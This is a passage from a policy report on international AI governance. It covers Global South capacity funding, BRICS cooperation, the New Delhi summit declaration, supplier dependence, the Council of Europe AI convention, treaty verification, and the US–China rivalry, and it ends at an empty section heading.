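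Cai and Guan distinguish between countries in the Global South by their influence and priorities. India, Brazil and the Gulf states can use their markets, money or diplomatic standing to influence rules. Most African Union members put development first, Southeast Asian countries keep their options open through non-binding regional guidelines, and Pacific and Caribbean states depend largely on outside organisations. Cai and Guan therefore expect only "issue-based coordination", which is looser than aligning rules and means taking common positions on subjects such as the price of computing power.

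They want the World Bank, regional development banks, UN agencies and the more capable countries of the Global South to open a financing window for AI capacity. It would pay for at least one shared computing centre per region, with 10,000 or more high-end chips and cheap computing time for the least developed countries. It would also help governments build local-language datasets and write purchasing guidelines. Within three years, it would put three to five certified technical regulators in each of the least developed countries.

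Cai and Guan do not estimate the cost of the window. At the chip and data-centre prices in Leicht's budget, a centre with 10,000 chips would cost a little under $1 billion. Training the regulators would cost far less. The UN lists just over 40 least developed countries, so at most about 200 people would need training. Training is probably the better place to start for a government with nobody who can interpret a safety test.

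The report also covers what governments should demand when they buy AI systems. A health ministry that stores its patient records in one supplier's format may later find that moving them costs more than accepting a price rise. Cai and Guan want contracts to guarantee that the buyer can move its data elsewhere, connect other software, obtain documentation for the model and leave in an orderly way. Suppliers would also have to train local engineers and hand over maintenance. Although the report was prepared for China's World AI Conference, its terms would apply to Chinese suppliers as well as American and European ones.

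Their third idea is for neighbouring countries to recognise one another's testing tools and trial results, starting with health, education, agriculture and climate, digital identity, and cross-border payments. This joint work depends on a rule, and a country could abuse it by passing products too easily to attract suppliers. Its neighbours would then accept products that should have failed. Cai and Guan ask only that foreign results have "reference validity", which seems to mean that a neighbour may rely on them but need not. That reduces the risk but also some of the savings.

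They concede that little of this exists yet. Most joint activity in the Global South still consists of declarations and working groups, without funding, mutual recognition or joint purchasing.

### What BRICS has done

Members of BRICS, the group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, have taken up both joint work and rules, so the two can be compared within one group. In *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, another Fudan report, Jiang (2026) counts eleven members with nearly half the world's population. In July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance at their summit in Rio de Janeiro.

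| | What the leaders endorsed in July 2025 | What members have set up together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | Support for AI in health, education, agriculture, energy and other sectors, including through open source | A joint AI research group, and a platform for matching companies and transferring technology |
| Talent | International cooperation to develop local AI talent | Training at a China–BRICS AI centre, and courses and a scholarship at an innovation centre in Xiamen |
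| Data | Fair access to good data for developing countries, and cooperation on multilingual datasets | An understanding on governing the data economy, but no common system for moving data across borders |
| Rules | General guidelines, and each country's right to its own regulatory framework | No common rules for AI |

Some of this joint work began before the statement. China launched its AI centre for BRICS in July 2024 and added the platform for companies in January 2025. In July 2026, Jiang was still expecting "more concrete outcomes" on applications from the next summit.

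Many of the projects Jiang describes are also national, or involve companies from outside BRICS. Ethiopia's AI institute works with the country's agriculture ministry to predict harvests from satellite and drone images. Brazil teaches AI skills to disadvantaged residents with help from Microsoft and IBM, and India runs training centres with Google and Amazon. BRICS has done more on applications and talent than on rules, but only a modest part of that work is joint.

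BRICS members have agreed on principles for AI but not on rules. Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches* reports that Sergey Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in the second half of 2025 that it was too early to speak of a unified AI framework. Ryabkov is Russia's "sherpa", the official who prepares BRICS summits for his government. Members were trying to bring their national positions closer and were not setting binding standards.

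The gap comes from who has to agree. China could propose and open a training centre on its own, then invite the others. A common rule needs eleven governments to agree, and the leaders said in their statement that they want standards set by consensus.

Training also requires less of members than common rules do. A member that sends engineers on a course in Xiamen loses a few weeks of their work, but one that accepts a common data rule may have to rewrite its own law. Russia, for instance, requires companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country, while Brazil lets data leave under strict conditions.

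Outsiders can also disrupt common rules more easily than training courses. According to Jiang, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates rely heavily on Western technology, while sanctions have forced Russia and Iran to develop their own. When Microsoft agreed in 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, the American government required G42 to give up equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. A BRICS rule that favoured members' technology would put the UAE in conflict with its American partners, whereas a BRICS scholarship would not create that conflict.

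Finally, a training centre is easier to verify than a regulator's audits, because anyone can see whether it has opened. But its opening is weak evidence that a ministry in Addis Ababa now uses AI better.

Sharing data is joint work that also depends on common rules. BRICS members want shared datasets in their own languages, but they can't pool medical or financial records without compatible privacy laws. Jiang finds that BRICS has nothing comparable to the EU's data protection regulation or the cross-border privacy system of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Until that changes, joint datasets will probably have to avoid personal information and use material such as satellite images or published texts in minority languages.

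*Political and legal aspects of BRICS cooperation*, a Russian academic article, views the missing rules more favorably. It describes BRICS as an "overlapping consensus", the philosopher John Rawls's term for an agreement on principles that each party can interpret to suit itself. According to the article, members never aimed for a common regulator, and soft commitments let very different governments work together. Its practical recommendations include faster mutual recognition of certificates and a joint language model for the Global South, so on this account, too, much of the useful work remains to be done.

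### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 brought the case for adoption to a much larger group. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsing the final declaration. The countries include the United States, China and every BRICS member except South Africa.

Two of the declaration's initiatives deal directly with diffusion, the spread of AI into use. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a framework for widening access to basic AI resources and supporting local innovation. The Global AI Impact Commons is a platform for copying successful uses from one country to another. If an Indian state had a good system for spotting crop disease, for example, Kenyan officials could learn how it worked and adapt it. The declaration also covers a shared collection of security tools and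 benchmarks, a network of scientific institutions, and guidance on retraining workers and saving energy.

But the governments only "take note" of the charter and the commons, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without promising to act. They also call both voluntary, and the declaration contains no budget or deadline for either.

That may be why so many governments signed. Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads* argues that the United States rejected the Paris summit's statement in 2025 because it could have led to international constraints, and accepted the New Delhi text because it could not. If so, the declaration is evidence that 90 governments are content to be associated with diffusion, but very little evidence of what any of them would give up for it.

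Some promises made around the summit were more specific. India said it would add 20,000 chips to the 38,000 it already offers to start-ups, researchers and students. The total would be nearly six times the size of the regional centre Cai and Guan propose, though India's programme is national.

Jiang also describes voluntary commitments from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and leading Indian developers. The companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics that help governments see how AI affects jobs and skills, and to evaluate their models better in neglected languages. If the companies follow through, a country with few engineers could benefit from both without contributing anything.

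### Whether adoption deepens dependence

The more thoroughly a country adopts foreign AI, the more harm a supplier can do by raising prices or withdrawing. A hospital that has just started using AI to schedule operations can manage without it for a week. Five years later, with fewer clerks and nobody who remembers the old system, it may not be able to. Brookings warns that this kind of dependence would expose a country's economic, social and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. The American suspension of foreign access in June 2026 was one such decision.

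Wealthy countries face this problem too. Jiang cites a Microsoft executive who suggested that the UAE would find it increasingly hard to return to Huawei's AI infrastructure, even if it wanted to, because moving between cloud systems is expensive.

Cai and Guan accept that if a donor provides equipment and a short course, the recipient may still depend on the supplier after the project ends. They propose paying for maintenance, negotiating skills and local staff from the beginning, so that the recipient can run and improve the system alone.

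Leicht recommends a different protection for each threat to a country's AI supply. To guard against price rises, a government should build software that can switch between models. Because a supplier may cut back its service to free up chips for its own training runs, a country should buy from data centres in several places and keep some capacity at home. To prepare for a complete cut-off, it needs secure facilities for national security work and perhaps a weaker model from a dependable ally, such as one from France's Mistral. Leicht admits that no country can eliminate this last risk, because running its whole economy on expensive home-built AI in peacetime would bankrupt it before the emergency came.

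These measures would have helped only partly in June. A contract does not bind the seller's government, so no clause could have kept the suspended models running. Portable data and replaceable software would have made it easier to switch to alternatives.

How much that is worth depends on how good the substitute has to be. If the RUSI commentary is right that models near the frontier suffice for most purposes, an open-weight model on local servers would make up for much of the loss. Leicht thinks competition may become so close that slightly weaker AI puts whole industries at a disadvantage. That seems plausible for cyber-defence and some export industries. But a ministry that wants harvest forecasts or patient reminders does not need the best model, and many limited-leverage states would start with uses like these.

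Leicht became more pessimistic about access during the spring, and in May predicted in *Threading the Needle* that frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". Reed (2026), who interviewed Leicht in June, summarises the fallback as asking what will remain scarce once intelligence is abundant. Energy is one candidate. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends national strategies for developing and using AI, and suggests that countries with cheap energy or cool climates, such as the Gulf states, Sweden, Canada and Finland, can use these advantages in bargaining. A small, hot country that imports its fuel needs another source of bargaining power.

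Countries that neglect rules could become dependent in another way. Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, writes that countries must either help draft standards now or import rules later that ignore their priorities. Cai and Guan would answer that a delegation without technical staff has little influence over a draft. They also fear that a country that copies a law as demanding as the EU's AI Act before it has basic data protection will use up its few experts on paperwork. They would have the weakest states start with data protection, transparent procurement, risk checks for the most important uses and training for regulators, then add rules for high-risk systems and model evaluation later.

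Suppliers will not wait for countries to complete this sequence. By the time a country can evaluate models, its hospitals may already depend on one it would have rejected. A ministry can partly protect itself by demanding exit and audit rights whenever it buys a system, even before parliament passes any AI law. A large supplier has little reason to grant such terms to one small ministry, so neighbouring countries have a better chance of getting them if they buy together.

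## The case for coordinating rules and enforcement

Countries that buy AI together may get better terms from a supplier, but the contract protects only the buyers. If criminals abroad use the same supplier's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital's rights to audit the supplier and end the contract won't help. People who want common rules to come first have cases like this in mind, where a government can't protect its citizens through its own choices about what to buy or build.

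The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three reasons why governments struggle to deal with harm from AI on their own: the harm crosses borders, governments differ widely in their ability to oversee AI, and companies can move their work to countries with weaker rules.

Companies can also play one regulator off against another. Suppose a safety test costs a company $15 million, and the company earns $10 million in each of several mid-sized countries. If one country demands the test, the company does better to leave than to comply, so it can credibly threaten to leave. If two countries demand the same test, the company can run it once and keep earning $20 million, so it does better to stay. But if they demand different tests at $15 million each, it can again credibly threaten to leave either country, so the two gain leverage only if their rules match.

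Joint projects don't solve this problem. If Leicht's $500 billion company succeeded, it would add one well-behaved developer to the market and leave the others largely policing themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no standardised external audits exist for the companies' safety frameworks, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. A public developer might shame its competitors into behaving better, but only if customers cared enough to switch.

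### Seven forms, from principles to inspection

The table lists seven forms of coordination, roughly in order from those that require almost nothing of a state to those that require a great deal.

| Form | What a state gives up | Staff and legal powers it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared principles | Very little, beyond some embarrassment if it ignores them | A few diplomats |
| Common definitions and incident reports | Its own definitions, and some secrecy about accidents | An office to receive reports, and the power to demand them from companies |
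| Technical standards | Its preferred test or format | Engineers who can sit on drafting committees and check products |
| Mutual recognition | The right to retest what a partner has approved | Testers whom partners trust, and a law accepting foreign certificates |
| Parallel laws | Control over the main content of a statute | A regulator that can investigate and fine |
| Joint investigations | Sole control of a case and its evidence | Investigators who can compel documents and share them abroad |
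| A treaty with inspection | The right to keep foreigners out of sensitive sites | Specialists in chips and data centres, rights of access, and agreed penalties |

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has agreed on shared principles for AI but not binding rules. *Beyond the Matrix*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes ASEAN's *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which ministers issued in February 2024 and expanded in January 2025 to cover generative AI. The guide sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability. Adoption is voluntary and national law takes precedence, in keeping with ASEAN's policy of not interfering in its members' affairs.

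ASEAN has a practical reason for this caution. In a ranking of governments' readiness for AI, Singapore came 2nd in the world, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. Laos would be unable to implement a binding rulebook that suited Singapore. But CSIS warns that uneven oversight invites abuse. It cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from June 2025, which found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data into Malaysian data centres and trained models there on chips that the United States does not let China buy. However, the engineers were evading an American export control, so the case is weak evidence about whether companies move to escape safety rules.

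The United Nations is at an even earlier stage, gathering evidence and holding discussions. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas the report covers, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel's report is joint work that any government can use.

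Governments, companies and researchers then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants wanted adaptive rules, a narrower digital divide and a shift from abstract ethics to implementation. These requests are not binding. New co-chairs are now preparing a second Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they build its agenda around the panel's findings, which would at least give governments the same evidence to debate.

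Common reporting has gone a little further. AI companies can describe how they manage risk through the G7's voluntary reporting framework, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found substantial variation among the reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 have separate provisions for incident reporting. A company might therefore have to report the same accident twice, under two definitions, and a government elsewhere might learn of it from the news.

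Technical standards exist for some of the easier subjects. ISO/IEC 42001, which the main international standards bodies published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and companies can choose to be certified to it. Developers have no common measure of danger. In the frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compared, a "high" risk rating requires OpenAI to add security controls and safeguards, Microsoft to carry out further review and mitigation, and Meta not to release the model. A government therefore could not tell from a "high" rating alone whether a model was about to be released.

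Mutual recognition of AI tests is still mostly a proposal, and the nearest working example concerns personal data. The EU lets data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges "adequate". *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a report from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, reports that the EU had made only 16 such decisions after seven years, covering 25 countries. If AI certificates followed the same path, most states with limited leverage would wait a long time for recognition.

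Joint investigations are rare. In 2020 the British and Australian privacy regulators began one into Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photographs of faces from the internet. They gathered evidence together but ruled separately, under their own laws. Britain fined Clearview about £7.5 million, but appeals over whether British law applied to the company went on for years. Working together made the evidence easier to collect but did not extend either regulator's legal powers.

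### The Council of Europe convention

The most developed attempt at parallel laws outside the EU is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and non-European states can also join the convention. The treaty has no inspectors. Each party promises to pass or keep its own measures on matters such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Each must also have a way to assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban some uses.

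The Council of Europe's AI treaty, opened for signature in September 2024, leaves large gaps (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must apply it to public authorities, but for private companies they can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights or democracy. The treaty would therefore mostly not cover a frontier model still inside a company's laboratory.

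Each party has to report within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards, on what it has done. A conference of the parties can then discuss problems, make recommendations and help to settle disputes. This suits a government that wants to comply and needs advice, but one that quietly stopped enforcing its law would face little more than an uncomfortable discussion with the other parties.

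The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories of the convention, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it by October 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU is not a member state, so all three must still come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

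### Governments against lobbyists

Advocates of coordination disagree about what the rules should be for. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, wants middle powers to regulate jointly because companies already work together to oppose regulation. Its commentary, written after the New Delhi summit, cites a count of 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. Restrictions on moving data across borders drew the most complaints, followed by digital services taxes and regulation of cloud services. Canada, the EU and Brazil were among the main targets.

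The Centre argues that the lobbyists present each rule as a trade barrier and then use American pressure to remove it, one country at a time. It partly blames an industry-dominated consultation for the failure of Bill C-27, Canada's proposed privacy and AI law. The 260 complaints show how much companies dislike these rules, but not how often their lobbying succeeds, and many of the rules have little to do with AI. Still, so many complaints suggest why a country would want the support of others when trade negotiators press it to drop a rule.

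The Centre thinks governments can start with laws they already have. A consumer agency can act against a chatbot designed to deceive people, and a competition authority can challenge the concentration of cloud services in three companies. Labour law could cover unsafe working conditions created by management software, and procurement rules could require any AI a government buys to be open to audit. This lowers the cost for a state with few specialists, because the state would train existing inspectors before creating a new regulator.

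A country that wanted market access, shared resources or a place in a joint research programme would then have to accept binding commitments on workers' rights, data and the environment. In effect, the Centre would use joint work to reward countries for accepting common rules. This could work if the project were able to exclude outsiders, but it could also shrink the project, since a country with cheap electricity and weak labour law might take its data centres elsewhere.

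The Centre complains that its own country, Canada, went to New Delhi to discuss partnerships without a functioning AI law to offer as a model. Canada's stake in Cohere also gives the government a direct interest in the profits of a company it may have to fine. The Centre says that weakening rules at home would make aligning them abroad meaningless.

### Regional rules

Turobov and colleagues doubt that the world needs one set of rules. They studied 327 documents on AI from ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and APEC, covering 2015 to 2024. All four repeatedly addressed the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy, but they proposed different tools. To reduce bias, for instance, APEC favours trials under a regulator's supervision, while ASEAN wants safeguards when a system goes into use and the African Union wants to close the underlying social gaps.

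Under the proposal of "functional equivalence", a regulator should judge a foreign law by whether it achieves the same outcome as the regulator's own law, even if the two look different. EU courts already apply a similar test to personal data, requiring "essentially equivalent" protection rather than identical laws. The proposal would still help countries that can protect people well without copying a long European statute.

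Regions would still disagree about data. The African Union and ASEAN tend to treat it as a national resource that foreigners could extract, whereas APEC and the G20 want it to circulate. Turobov and colleagues think no single framework can combine these positions, and they expect a global treaty on AI ethics to fail. They instead propose agreeing on narrow exceptions, such as sharing weather data for climate research or health data in a pandemic. They also propose that the region with the most experience in each sector go first, with the African Union and ASEAN leading on farming and APEC on medical diagnosis.

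Their evidence shows shared interests better than shared results. They count a theme as common when each group's documents mention it at least eight times, which measures what officials write about. They say that ASEAN's audits and the EU's data protection law both make algorithms accountable, but CSIS points out that ASEAN's guide has no means of enforcement. Showing that the two are equivalent would take more staff than comparing two statutes, because someone would have to compare what happens to people in both places, such as how often a wrongly refused borrower gets the decision reversed.

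Turobov and colleagues reply that training is a form of enforcement, because a country without qualified staff can't carry out complex safety checks however severe the penalty. This argument is convincing for a willing government that lacks skills, but much less convincing for a company in California that understands the rule and doesn't want to follow it.

They also deny that regional variety leads to a race to the bottom. They argue that companies care about skilled workers and good governance as well as the cost of compliance, so regions compete to improve. Their evidence is largely the groups' own statements about responsible AI, but few governments would say anything different. Whether there is a race to the bottom probably depends on what is being regulated. A hospital tool has to work where the patients are, so its maker can't avoid local rules by moving. But a developer can train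 a frontier model almost anywhere with enough chips and power, and a regional rule on farming or credit would not affect that training.

### A treaty on dangerous AI

Those who want middle powers to press for an international agreement against dangerous AI development worry most about training. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) is one of the papers associated with this position. The argument begins with a country such as Canada or Chile, which can't win the AI race between the United States and China or stop it alone. If a developer loses control of a system, or the two powers fight over who wins, the country suffers anyway. If one of them wins peacefully, the country has to hope that the winner treats it well.

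Ordinary regulation would not help much, because the danger could arise before there is a product to regulate. Only a rule that binds the leading developers and their governments would address it. So, the argument goes, middle powers should use their influence to get such a rule, even if they lose some trade. People who expect slower AI progress or manageable dangers will not think the rule is worth the lost trade.

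Middle powers do have some influence. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht mentions that they could slow AI down by restricting supplies the industry needs, such as the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines, or by adopting rules that reduce what AI companies earn abroad. He regards both as dangers. He argues that countries would turn to them out of desperation after failing to secure a place in the AI economy, and that the United States and China would still have their home markets. A treaty advocate could use the same measures deliberately, offering to lift them once the two powers agree to limits.

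William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, thinks such a treaty could not be enforced. In *The Future of Multilateralism* (2026), he argues that a deal on military technology without tough inspection is worse than none, because honest states restrict themselves while others cheat. He cites credible evidence that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have all broken the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no enforcement mechanism. Inspectors can count warheads and measure uranium enrichment, but with AI, he says, there would be "no way of knowing" whether a government was running a forbidden programme.

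That is too strong for the largest programmes, because a project on the scale Leicht costed would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, since the same building could be training a forbidden model or running hospital software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes hardware-based methods for verifying that only authorised processes are running, but some need specialised hardware and none can detect every threat. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous project will also fit into a smaller building.

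Inspectors would also have to visit often. If a forbidden training run takes four months and leaves no trace, one surprise visit a year has a one-in-three chance of catching it. Continuous monitoring of the chips would be more likely to catch it, but the United States and China would have to let foreigners install the monitoring equipment in some of their most valuable facilities.

Some countries would give up much more than others under the treaty. Chile gives up nothing by promising never to train a model it could not afford, so a hundred such signatures would not bring an agreement much closer. The Netherlands would make a real sacrifice if it withheld ASML's machines. A campaign therefore depends on the few middle powers that have something to withhold, and the others can contribute mainly by helping those few resist retaliation.

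Where inspection is impossible, Hague wants countries to agree on norms of responsible behaviour. A group of countries recently did so for military AI, without the United States or China. He also suggests small agreements on narrower hazards. About two-thirds of the world's roughly 1,000 DNA-synthesis companies are in nine countries, including the United States, China, India and Britain. If those nine required DNA-making machines to screen for dangerous sequences, they would reduce the risk from an AI-designed virus, whichever model designed it. Screening would not address the risk of a developer losing control of its own system.

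### Sovereignty, experiments and delay

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three drawbacks of coordinating across borders: governments lose some sovereignty, they have less room to experiment with different rules, and the negotiations are slow.

Advocates answer concerns about sovereignty by arguing that coordination does not require identical laws. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends shared ways of testing models, technical standards and incident reports, with attention to the gaps between national systems. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) expects governments to keep tailoring their rules to national priorities, as they do in finance and health care, but wants those rules to be compatible enough for AI services to cross borders. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives defines sovereignty as the democratic authority to govern AI. By that definition,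 a country that drops its rules whenever a company threatens to leave has little sovereignty to lose by coordinating. These replies work for standards and reports, but a country that admits foreign inspectors does give up some sovereignty, and its parliament should probably know that before it votes.

A stronger objection is that shared rules would leave less room for experiment when nobody yet knows which rules work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to assess in detail how the new requirements in the EU, South Korea and California affect companies' risk management. If 30 countries had copied one of these laws, they might all have copied the same mistake. Turobov and colleagues propose that regulators run supervised trials and share the results, and the Council of Europe convention also calls on its parties to set up controlled environments for testing. Governments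 could agree on what to measure and report but choose their own remedies, and later compare the results. The case for letting rules differ is weaker where one country's failed experiment could harm everyone else.

Slow talks are a serious problem because AI changes within months. Two years after the Council of Europe convention opened for signature, it still lacked most of the ratifications it needs. The UN panel has pointed out that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) considers uniform global rules unrealistic for now and recommends starting locally, with procedures that other countries can later connect to their own. For example, two neighbouring countries could adopt the same incident form this year without waiting for a conference.

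Negotiators could also have the first agreement expire after a short period, such as three years. Fearon's model implies that states would then hold out less for better terms. However, a company might put off complying for those three years.

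## The case that the United States and China set the limits

Two neighbouring countries can adopt a common form for reporting AI incidents this year, but they will learn little from it unless the companies that build frontier AI fill it in. Most of those companies are under US or Chinese jurisdiction. The United States also has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If every other country signed a treaty on AI training and obeyed it, about nine-tenths of that computing power would still be outside the treaty.

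Some analysts conclude that other states can neither build much together nor enforce common rules unless the two leading powers allow it.

### Four barriers

In 2026 the London think tank Chatham House described four barriers that make binding coordination on AI difficult, if not impossible, for now. The most important is deadlock between the United States and China. The United States has no reason to restrict its companies through a treaty because it can regulate them at home, and it currently prefers to shield them from regulation. China can't accept inspections that let outsiders see confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Both countries also think the first to build superintelligence might gain an advantage no rival can match, so slowing down alone looks very dangerous to them.

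Other governments adjust to the United States and China. The EU has shifted its attention from safety to competitiveness, and the British government promised AI regulation but has concentrated on attracting American investment. Many poorer countries put access to chips, data and infrastructure ahead of writing their own rules.

The American side of the deadlock is less firm than it looks, because the United States has a reason to want an agreement with China. A domestic law can't protect Americans from a model that a Chinese company has trained and released. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, complained in November 2026 that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But his remedy was for American companies to stay ahead, so the administration may not see the threat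 as a reason for an agreement.

A strong international body might help break the deadlock, but Chatham House doesn't think one exists. The UN generally can't override its members on technology, and it lacks the speed and technical staff to keep up with AI. Because it works by consensus, reluctant governments can weaken any text. The United States has withdrawn from the World Health Organization and other international commitments, while China is strengthening its own parallel institutions.

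The summits of 2026 mostly fit this description. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part in July's UN dialogue only at working level, and that the dialogue has a mandate for just one more session, in May 2027. The G7's voluntary reporting framework for AI companies was updated in May 2026, but the leaders' texts a month later did not mention it.

Governments also have much less money and expertise than the companies they would regulate. Chatham House compares an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $527 billion in 2026 with the €1 billion set aside to implement and enforce the EU's AI Act. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. Regulators therefore depend largely on what developers choose to report or let them test.

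The comparison exaggerates the problem, since regulating an industry costs far less than running it, as with food inspection. A regulator needs skilled testers, some computing power and a legal right to examine the model. The government that hosts the developer can get that access most easily. Under an American executive order of June 2026, companies can choose to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and the country's AI testing centre has agreements with five large developers. A government that hosts no developer has much less to offer in exchange for similar access.

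The last barrier is a lack of shared facts. Trust in governments, media and scientific institutions has fallen across democracies, and AI companies still run most of the technical tests on their own models. Two governments can't agree on whether a developer has broken a rule about dangerous models unless they agree on whether its model is dangerous.

This is probably the weakest of the four barriers. At a July 2026 forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants thought the main international assessments were converging on similar risks. They also noted that Chinese AI law includes the *International AI Safety Report*'s categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. The United States and China seem to disagree more about what each should give up to prevent harm than about what the risks are.

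### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House concludes that a substantive and durable system may emerge only in a crisis, when the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighs the drawbacks of coordinating. This is close to a truism, because governments rarely act when acting would hurt them more than doing nothing. But it is a real prediction if it means that warnings short of a disaster won't be enough to produce such a system.

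Events in 2026 partly test this argument. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the announcement the turning point in the movement to restart talks between the two powers. By mid-May, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

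A warning therefore got the two governments talking, but it did not get them to accept rules. Alarm can also lead a government to act alone. In June, the United States cut off foreign access to Mythos and a related model without negotiating with anyone. After a real disaster, each power might likewise tighten its own controls and blame the other. A government that expects such a crisis to produce a treaty would be wise to prepare a draft in advance.

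### Drezner's great powers

Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, argued more generally in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that global regulation works when the great powers agree on it and fails when they do not, whatever companies, activists and international organisations want. He defined a great power as a government with a very large internal market. Foreign companies will change their products to sell in such a market, and its government can better withstand a loss of trade. Whether great powers agree depends largely on how much each would have to change its existing rules.

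His theory predicts four outcomes, depending on whether the great powers agree with one another and with everyone else.

| | Great powers agree with one another | Great powers disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other states' interests are close to theirs | Harmonised standards, which nearly everyone follows | Rival standards, with each power recruiting followers |
| Other states' interests are far from theirs | Club standards, which the great powers write in a small forum and press on the rest | Sham standards, which governments sign and nobody enforces |

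Drezner's example of rival standards was genetically modified food, for which the United States and the EU promoted different rules. His example of club standards was international finance, where rich countries wrote the codes and expected poorer ones to adopt them. For AI, the theory predicts that as long as the United States and China disagree, other countries will get either two competing sets of rules or declarations without force. If the two powers did agree, smaller states might have to accept terms they had no part in writing.

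In Drezner's theory, the United States and China aren't necessarily the only powers that set the limits. His great powers in 2007 were the United States and the EU, because he measured power by market size. By that measure the EU still belongs in the group, even though it has few frontier developers. Chatham House measures power mainly by who builds AI, and observes that companies and governments outside the EU have yet to follow its AI rules as they followed some of its earlier ones.

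Which measure is better depends on the rule. A large market gives a government leverage over products such as medical chatbots. Hosting the developer probably matters more for rules about training, which happens before anything goes on sale.

### What each bloc offers

The two powers are now recruiting partners. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical minerals. China proposed its counterpart, an intergovernmental body called the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025, and 29 countries agreed to found it on 16 July 2026.

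| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea, the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Chile | 29 founding signatories, including Russia, Brazil, Pakistan, Serbia and Cuba |
| Formal duties | A non-binding declaration | Few clear commitments so far |
| Informal duties | Staying out of competing initiatives | None that Beijing has announced |
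| Benefits on offer | Technology partnerships, factory jobs and a place in American supply chains | Help with building AI at home and a voice in setting standards |

Ten signatories joined Pax Silica at its second summit, in June 2026. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement, and more than a dozen other countries took part as affiliates. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a broader statement on AI opportunity that favours economic growth over heavy regulation.

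Pax Silica's funding is modest. Tanner and colleagues describe a call for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The first is a tracking system to speed shipments of chips and minerals through ports, starting in Panama. Several participants in the July forum questioned what the initiative had to offer without a public roadmap. Many signatories mainly want assurance that they will keep access to American frontier models.

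The Chinese organisation has a different membership. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian founders, and Xinhua has announced that the organisation's headquarters will be in Shanghai. Participants at the July forum complained that it had few African members and looked more concerned with appearances than commitments. The first complaint seems overstated, since about a third of the founders are African. The second is harder to dismiss because the organisation has had little time to do anything.

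China has so far helped other countries mostly by releasing open-weight models. Countries can use these models without joining an agreement, so they have less reason to join one, as with the pooled research centre. The United States can offer things it can also withhold, such as licences for advanced chips, so it can ask for more in return.

### The draft letter

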